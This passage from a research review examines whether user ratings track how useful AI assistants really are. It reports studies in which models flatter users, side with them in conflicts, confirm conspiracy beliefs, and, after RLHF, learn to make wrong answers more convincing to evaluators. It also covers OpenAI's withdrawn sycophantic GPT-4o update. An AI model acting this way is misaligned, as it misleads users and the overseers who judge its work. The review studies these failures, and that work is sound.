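### Judgements that matched the results

In some cases from the same studies, people's judgements agreed with measured results. In the clearest one, Mozannar and colleagues counted how often programmers using autocomplete pressed a key to accept a suggestion, which companies sometimes treat as a sign of quality. The models ranked in the same order by acceptance rate as by helpfulness rating, with GPT-3.5 first at 15%, then CodeLlama-7b at 9% and CodeLlama-34b at 5%.

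The researchers then checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the person's code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. CodeLlama-34b did better than CodeLlama-7b on this measure, as it had on speed. Programmers can accept a suggestion after a glance, but they have usually read it, and perhaps run it, before deciding to keep it. Some apparently corrected their first impressions within a minute.

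Shen and Tamkin's participants also judged their own learning correctly, at least as groups. Those who had worked without AI rated their learning higher on a 7-point scale, and they also scored higher on the quiz. Both groups reported high enjoyment, so a question about enjoyment would not have revealed the difference. But the participants answered after taking the quiz, which had just shown them what they did and didn't understand. The students in the maths experiment noticed no loss from using GPT Base. It would be useful to know how Shen and Tamkin's programmers would have rated their learning before the quiz.

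METR's second trial provides weaker evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. Using the trial's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI cut the time for tasks on which developers had expected to save at least an hour by about 12%, compared with 5% for the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margin of error, so the result could be due to chance. If it is real, the developers were better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at estimating the size of the benefit. That would resemble the first trial, in which developers forecast the length of tasks fairly well but misjudged AI's effect on it.

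In the two stronger cases, people had seen how the assistant's work turned out before the researchers recorded their judgement. The programmers had seen the code in place, and the learners had tried to answer questions without help. But in the HIPAA task, participants had only Copilot's answer and their own reading of an unfamiliar program.

Older research on software and teaching found similarly weak links. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) combined data from 73 studies of software users. The correlations of satisfaction with speed and with accuracy were both below 0.2, so people who were more satisfied with a program were only slightly more likely to have worked quickly or accurately.

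For teaching, the best evidence comes from large courses in which different teachers prepare their classes for the same exam. Early reviews found that classes with better-rated teachers did moderately better in the exam. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed this research in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and concluded that the link was largely an artefact of small studies, since the large ones showed little or none. Comparing teachers' ratings with their classes' exam results is similar to comparing assistants' ratings with their usefulness. It is a harder test of ratings than many comparisons of AI models, because teachers of the same course at one university probably differ less in competence than a strong and a weak model do.

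### When users can judge help well

Users can judge help most easily when they can check the result. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, developers could see the automatic tests their web server had to pass, so they could tell that code was wrong if it failed, however well Copilot had explained it. No such test exists for whether a hospital's software protects its records properly, so the user has to rely on whether the answer sounds right. Wrong answers often sound right when they are fluent.

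Ratings also track usefulness better when users give them after seeing the consequences. A maths student who copies a tutor's solution benefits at once but does worse in the exam, so a rating given before the exam reflects only the benefit. A rating given afterwards could reflect both, but only if the student connected the bad mark with the copying and not with a hard exam or a poor night's sleep.

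People who cannot test an answer can still judge it if they know the subject. A doctor would probably have discarded many of the models' wrong suggestions in Bean and colleagues' experiment immediately. The participants could not, and people often consult an assistant because they lack the knowledge to judge its answer. Ratings from experts are therefore more informative about accuracy, though experts may not need the same kind of help as ordinary users. Without knowledge or a test, people have to rely on cues such as the assistant's confidence or reputation. In the experiment with true and false descriptions of models, reputation influenced participants' ratings before they had typed anything.

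The developers in METR's first trial had all of these advantages. They knew their projects well, could test their code and had usually finished within hours. They could probably tell good code from bad, and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But they misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Users who can recognise a correct answer can choose the more accurate of two assistants. To work out how much time an assistant has saved, they also need a comparison with working without it, which they rarely see. A developer could make a rough comparison by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, as METR did, and recording the times.

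The woman in Leeds knows her work and her manager far better than the assistant does, so she can tell at once if its advice rests on a misunderstanding. Within days she can find out whether talking to her manager helped. It may take years to become clear whether she was right to stay or leave, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

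## Ratings of personal advice and of agreement

Personal advice is harder for a rater to check than code or a maths solution. The assistant in Leeds had only the woman's account of her manager. If she left out two missed deadlines, it could give advice that fitted her account but was wrong for her actual situation, and she would find that hard to notice. She also rated the assistant before acting on any of its advice.

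That evening she could judge only how the conversation felt, and to someone describing a grievance, agreement feels much like being understood. An assistant that asks how the manager might see things may seem to have missed the point, even if it is a better adviser than one that calls the manager unreasonable. In HUMAINE, where most people wanted information, flattery gave an answer only a small advantage. Agreement probably matters more in a personal dispute, where people have a stake in being right.

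### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advisers. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that columnists or Reddit users had already answered. They added 2,000 posts in which people described a conflict on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole and readers voted that the writer was in the wrong. They also collected 6,560 statements by people who had done, or were considering, something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto their own work.

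Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) set out the main measure in an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title:

Endorsement rate = affirming answers / (affirming answers + rejecting answers)

A language model sorted the answers, and the formula excludes those that were neutral or helped without comment. For the median model, it counts 885 of the 3,027 advice answers and 1,432 of the 6,560 answers to harmful statements. The rates therefore describe the minority of answers that openly took a side, although the models still endorsed more than people did when the researchers counted the excluded answers in other ways. For the Reddit posts, the models could reply only with the forum's abbreviations for guilty or not guilty.

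| What the user wrote | Human endorsement rate | Average model endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| Posts the forum had condemned | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions | Not given | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans. The figure is almost certainly in percentage points. For the advice requests, the paper reports a gap of 48 above the human rate of 39%, which puts the models at 87%. A 48% increase would put them at only 58%. For the Reddit posts, a percentage increase is undefined because the human rate is zero. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which rounds to the published figure, although two of those numbers are gaps between models and humans and the other is a rate for the models alone. Reading the figure as percentage points makes the result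 for ordinary advice stronger, since the models backed the user more than twice as often as people did.

The models cleared the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts, which shows that they missed faults the forum saw, but not that they lean towards the writer. The forum had condemned every writer, and the models had only two verdicts to choose from, so choosing at random would have cleared about half of them. To test for a lean, researchers would also need posts in which the forum had cleared the writer.

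The models compared included GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4o older than the update that OpenAI withdrew for being too sycophantic. Newer models have since replaced them, so current rates may be higher or lower.

### Agreement and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In each of two experiments, about 800 people imagined that they had written a Reddit post the forum had condemned, then read a single reply that either backed them or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot, GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", or as the opposite.

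Everyone then answered questions on scales that ran up to 7. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of getting the agreeing version instead of the disapproving one. Willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
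|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

A developer who chose between the two chatbots using any of the last four rows would have picked the one that left people less willing to reconcile. The invented assistants Ash, Birch and Cedar showed the same pattern, but in this study researchers randomly assigned real people to each chatbot.

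However, the measured outcome is an intention, which people reported minutes after the conversation. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour when they looked at the messages participants wrote to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Nobody followed up to see whether anyone really apologised or whether a friendship recovered.

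It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. For the imagined ones, the forum's verdict is a rough standard, and people who felt more in the right had moved away from it. The live chatbot approved or disapproved regardless of what the user told it, so the disapproving version would have pressed even a blameless person to apologise. People who used the agreeing version were less willing to repair the relationship, and that may sometimes have been the better judgement.

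People in the live chats preferred the agreeing chatbot, but they still gave decent ratings to the one instructed to find their conduct unacceptable. The agreeing chatbot scored 0.46 points higher on quality, a lead of about 9%, which implies that the disapproving one averaged about 5 out of 7.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues wrote the replies in both a warm, human-like tone and a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement raised people's ratings of the reply's quality, but tone had no significant effect on those ratings, on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the conflict. The experiment could therefore separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy, which the month-long UK trial could not, but it tested only a single written reply. Cheng and colleagues also did not ask about likeability or engagingness, the two ratings that warmth raised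 in the UK trial.

In the other experiment with imagined conflicts, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the author's integrity 1.09 points more than participants who were told that an AI had written it. But replies that agreed with participants shifted their view of who was right by about the same amount in both groups, so a low rating doesn't mean that the advice had little effect.

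The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Participants still often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the live chats, participants described the disapproving version this way about as often. Few people seem to have noticed that the chatbot's position was fixed before they typed anything.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

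Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, they could not tell whether the differences arose because agreement made people more confident, because disapproval made them less confident, or both.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic assistant that supported the user's views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Some experiments also included a challenging assistant, which pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. Because the model tends to affirm people without being asked, the researchers ran each neutral reply through it a second time to remove validating language.

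In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral assistant did, or make them worse at considering that person's perspective. These questions differ from the ones Cheng and colleagues asked, but the result suggests that much of the earlier effect came from the disapproving chatbot lowering people's confidence.

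Another 391 people discussed a situation of their own and then rated the support they received. The sycophantic assistant scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support (validation and recognition of the person's strengths). For practical advice and new perspectives, the gap was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. The halo effect was again incomplete, because feeling better supported did not lead people to rate the advice as better.

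Ibrahim and colleagues then had 500 people each describe a personal situation and discuss it in three short exchanges with each assistant, without knowing which was which. When asked which assistant they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Li and colleagues had used a similar question to measure how engaging a chatbot is. The answers are better evidence of which assistant people like talking to than of which one gives sound advice.

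The reasons people gave support that reading. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. Whichever assistant they picked, people were about equally likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Useful advice may therefore have mattered to all of them, but it doesn't explain why the sycophantic assistant won. Ibrahim and colleagues go further than these data allow and conclude that people did not choose it for the quality of its advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so some people want to hear objections and know why they want them.

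### Three weeks of agreement

In the largest of these experiments, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks with the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or with none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most damage in such situations.

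The sycophantic assistant got the highest ratings on nearly every measure. People found its conversations more helpful than those with either of the other two assistants, felt better after them, felt more understood and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. The higher helpfulness rating seems to conflict with the results from single conversations, in which people saw no advantage in practical advice. But "helpful" probably covers more than advice, since someone who feels calmer after a conversation can truthfully call it helpful. A company that treats the score as a rating of the advice alone will therefore misinterpret it.

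Of these ratings, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks, and it rose fastest with the sycophantic assistant. In the month-long UK trial, the sense of being understood fell. The two studies differed in many ways, including the underlying model, the topics and the question itself, which in the UK also covered feeling connected to the assistant. Habituation may therefore depend on what the assistant does, and people may tire of shows of friendship faster than they tire of agreement.

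Outside the conversations, the sycophantic assistant made no detectable difference, compared with the neutral one, to people's mood over the period, their intellectual humility or how well they felt other people understood them. People who used the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as before, but rated their satisfaction with those interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The gap between how well people felt understood by the AI and by other humans was 0.56 points with the neutral assistant and 0.13 with the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues think people were less satisfied with friends and family because they compared them with the AI.

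That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Satisfaction differed by a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. They also randomized which assistant people used but not how understood people felt, so something else about the sycophantic assistant could have lowered satisfaction. For instance, its advice was more self-focused than the other assistants' advice, and acting on it could make an evening with friends go worse.

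A single conversation had a similar effect on expectations in an experiment with 592 people. Those who had just used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough. That feeling helps someone who is going in circles over a small worry but harms someone who needed to hear a friend's objection, and both would give the assistant the same high rating.

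### Support that people chose or got anyway

People who rate a commercial assistant have usually chosen to use it, and that choice affects the ratings. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covers 944 people, who knew which kind of partner they had.

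Participants who had chosen the AI rated it well above a human partner, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction. Those who had chosen a human rated the AI no higher than a human for empathy or enjoyment, though they were somewhat more satisfied with it. The two groups rated the AI differently even though its replies were equally empathic in both when scored by a language model.

Shi and colleagues attribute the high ratings to choice, but they could not assign people to want an AI. The people who chose one already believed it was much less judgemental than a human, and they might have rated it highly even if they had not chosen it. Either way, ratings from existing users poorly predict how other people would rate it. If a clinic replaced its human helpline with an AI that its users loved, callers who had hoped for a person would probably rate it lower.

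Preferences also shifted after the conversations. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics, but barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. If people who prefer AI also rate it more generously, an assistant's ratings could rise over time even if its support doesn't improve.

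### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

A rating might still be useful if it showed which advice people would act on. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested this with 2,302 UK adults. Most of them discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received tips about hobbies. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have claimed to follow the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had.

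Right after the conversation, participants had rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to others, and how strongly they intended to follow it. Their intention to follow the advice was the best predictor of whether they did. They were also slightly more likely to follow more surprising advice, which counts against the idea that people follow only advice they already wanted to hear. Ratings of value, safety and concreteness did not improve the prediction.

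The lack of a link with value is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who find advice valuable usually intend to follow it. An analysis that already includes intention therefore leaves little for value to explain. It is fairer to say that people could predict their own behaviour reasonably well. This supports the ratings somewhat, but it doesn't show whether the advice did people any good.

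Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who had not, but the same was true of people who had followed tips about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

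Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The well-being score combined broad questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and job satisfaction. Advice that improved someone's CV or got them to see a dentist could be useful without changing that score within three weeks.

At the follow-up, participants said whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better, which is close to saying whether they endorsed it in hindsight. Neither their answers nor their measured well-being differed between conversations about personal problems and conversations about hobbies. When the assistant had personal details about the user, people who followed its advice gave the advice slightly more credit for making them feel better, and well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher. The later ratings matched measured well-being in both comparisons,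 perhaps partly because both record how people say they feel.

### Thumbs-up for conversations that could mislead

Researchers instructed the assistants in these experiments, and most of the participants were paid. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what users of Anthropic's Claude do unprompted. They searched for "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values.

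In the clearest cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them, called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word. The term covers only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could therefore mislead the patient, but most patients benefit from the visit.

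Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs. But moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This pattern was consistent across subjects and all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

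Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users seemed to have handed an action or a moral judgement over to Claude and suffered for it, but it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

The low ratings partly result from the method. Regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify harmful actions, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The contrast is still informative. People who sent a message and saw it backfire could connect the result with the advice, whereas those who had come to believe in a conspiracy generally kept believing it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

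These data can't show that users rewarded the risky behaviour itself. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and each rating applies to the whole conversation, which may have been helpful in other ways. People who seek validation may also be more likely to give a thumbs-up. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues partly address this problem because they varied the assistant's behaviour and found that people rate agreement more highly.

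### A test of a preference model

If users approve of such conversations, a reward model trained on human judgements might learn to score them highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which they call a preference model. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so its training did not rely only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The researchers used 360 artificial conversations, chosen from 3,600 because they were especially likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another Claude model judged which ones were disempowering. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that score well with the preference model.

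Suppose half of the answers to some request are disempowering and N is 4. An indifferent preference model will keep a disempowering answer 50% of the time. One that always ranks disempowering answers lower will keep one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. One that always ranks them higher will keep one about 94% of the time.

As N grew, the share of disempowering answers did not change substantially with Anthropic's preference model, much as with the indifferent one. The preference model did not favour these answers, as users did in their thumbs ratings, but it did not penalise them either, so training against it alone would probably not change the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues add that their judge sometimes classified similar answers differently. Random errors of that kind would hide a weak preference in either direction. The requests were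 also far from typical, so the test is weak evidence about everyday use.

### When the raters may be right

A preference for agreement is not always a mistake, though much of this research treats it as one. Someone who has already left a relationship and can't sleep may want company rather than a review of the decision. If an assistant makes that person feel understood for half an hour, the high rating reflects a real benefit. In the three-week trial, people felt better after conversations with the sycophantic assistant, and their mood over the whole period was no worse than with the neutral or challenging one.

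An assistant that agrees with the user can also be right. Cheng and colleagues deliberately used conflicts in which the forum had found the writer at fault, but many people who ask for advice have done nothing wrong, and some blame themselves for another person's bad behaviour. An assistant that tells these people they weren't at fault is giving accurate advice, and a rater who welcomes it has judged well. To find out whether people reward agreement or accuracy, researchers would have to include conflicts in which the user was in the right and compare the ratings.

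Letting an assistant decide can also be reasonable. People defer to doctors and accountants because they lack the time or knowledge to work everything out, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not in itself a harm. A user who dreads writing to a landlord may be content to send the assistant's letter unchanged, if it says what they mean. The risk in ordinary matters also seems low. In the UK advice trial, a filter caught potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the assistant's messages, and fewer than 1% of participants would have seen any without the filter.

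However, people need to know something about an adviser to defer sensibly. A patient can assume that a doctor has trained for years and will sometimes give unwelcome news. People who ask a loyal friend whether they were in the wrong know to discount the answer a little. The participants who called an agreeing chatbot "objective" probably did not discount its answers in this way.

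## What happens when a model is trained on ratings

Suppose the assistant had shown the woman in Leeds two replies instead of one. The first suggested that she talk to her manager. The second called the manager unreasonable and praised her for seeing it, and she chose that one. Her choice may do her little harm, since she can reconsider the next day. But the company can use it, along with many thousands of others, to change how the assistant answers everyone.

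### From a stored choice to a reward model

The stored record contains her request, the reply she chose and the reply she rejected. It need not contain her reason, and it can't contain what happened later with her manager. Developers use such records to train a reward model, often a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

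Loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

- r(x, y₁) is the reward model's score for y₁, the reply the person chose, given the request x.
- r(x, y₀) is its score for y₀, the rejected reply.
- σ, the logistic function, turns the difference between the scores into the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would choose y₁ over y₀.
- −log turns a high probability into a small loss and a low probability into a large one.

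If the two replies have equal scores, the estimated probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores one point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore corrects the reward model most where it gave the chosen reply the lowest probability.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each score r equal to the natural logarithm of a strength p, so these scores are only relative too. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, those replies will score higher, even for requests that nobody has rated.

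### From a reward model to a changed assistant

In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the assistant's original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the ideal result of this process, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as

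new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β · r(x, y))

Here β sets how strongly training pursues reward at the expense of staying close to the original.

This formula can greatly amplify a slight preference. In HUMAINE, extra flattery raised an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 53%, or odds of 1.12 to one. Suppose a reward model learns exactly that preference, and the assistant flatters half of the time before training. At β = 1, the trained assistant flatters 53% of the time. Each further unit of β multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.12, so at β = 10 they are 3.1 to one and the assistant flatters 76% of the time. At β = 20, it flatters 91% of the time.

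### Choosing the best-rated of sixteen

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies, shows what a rise in ratings can consist of. Suppose that

Rating = 2 × usefulness + pleasantness

These raters have sensible priorities, since they give a unit of usefulness twice the weight of a unit of pleasantness. Suppose also that usefulness and pleasantness are independent and normally distributed across the candidate replies, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 respectively. The replies then differ much more in pleasantness than in usefulness, which is plausible when one model writes them all, because its knowledge stays the same while its tone can easily vary.

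Doubled usefulness has a standard deviation of 1, so it adds 1 to the rating's variance. Pleasantness adds 4, so the rating has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best-rated of 16 replies raises the rating by an average of 1.77 × 2.24, or about 4 points.

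The four-point gain divides between pleasantness and usefulness in proportion to the variance each contributes. Pleasantness accounts for four-fifths of the gain, about 3.2 points, and usefulness for the other 0.8. Each unit of usefulness counts for two points, so usefulness rose by 0.4 units. Choosing on usefulness alone would have raised it by 0.9 units. Choosing on ratings still helped, but a developer who took the four points as a measure of extra usefulness would be badly misled.

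The outcome is worse if pleasant replies tend to be less useful, for example because they leave out bad news. With a correlation of c between the two qualities, usefulness changes in proportion to its covariance with the rating, which is 0.5 + c. Below −0.5, choosing better-rated replies makes them less useful:

| Correlation between usefulness and pleasantness | Change in rating | Change in pleasantness | Change in usefulness |
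|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.95 | +3.16 | +0.39 |
| −0.5 | +3.06 | +3.06 | 0 |
| −0.8 | +2.37 | +3.16 | −0.39 |

The rating rises in every row, so a developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether usefulness has risen or fallen.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models can make an assistant more or less sycophantic, depending on the prompt. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N replies, made the assistant more sycophantic as N grew. On the other prompts, it made the assistant less sycophantic. The assistant was more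 sycophantic overall after full reinforcement learning than before it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour) and whether users like them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

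To use invented numbers, suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. If the signals are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer ends up 0.7 points behind. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the same scores put it 0.2 points ahead.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no launch test. The company launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

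The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

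OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned to try some versions on volunteers first.

This is a real case in which users' approval led a company to release a worse assistant. It doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it discovered the mistake, so feedback may have helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it.

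### Do people's choices teach sycophancy?

Researchers had suspected that ratings encourage sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but the crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness.

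Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, though the comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

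Assistants sometimes repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. Using this preference model for best-of-N sampling made this rarer, but using it for reinforcement learning made it more common.

Later work has weakened the claim that people generally prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human choices. Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons where people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage where they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column covers cases in which the user made an invalid claim about morals or a relationship, where agreement is most clearly a fault.

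| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Some of the preference for agreement was also justified. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But a reward model trained on many such cases could learn to reward agreement in general.

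The Chatbot Arena figure of +23.4 is the most worrying for companies that train on their own users' ratings, because Arena voters judge answers to requests they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such voters reward agreement more than independent judges do, because they may believe the mistake in the request. The last column fits this conjecture, but the overall gaps do not, because HH-RLHF has the largest. The datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, so testing the conjecture would require an experiment in which both kinds of judge rate the same answers.

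Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked when in training sycophancy appears. They tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, and only then does preference training begin. Two of the models had a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows how often each model sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral:

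| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure and how much they validated users who asked for advice. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered sycophancy in another four and left it unchanged in one.

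This is good evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't rule out that ratings contributed. Other companies' models wrote much of the material used for supervised fine-tuning, and those models had already been through preference training. People's choices could therefore have shaped the example answers that the small models learned to imitate.

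### More convincing without being more correct

Besides agreeing with users, an assistant can win undeserved approval by learning to make its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

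After training, evaluators approved the models' work more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the work was hardly more accurate. In the main measure of deception, the researchers looked at wrong answers and counted how many the evaluators accepted:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
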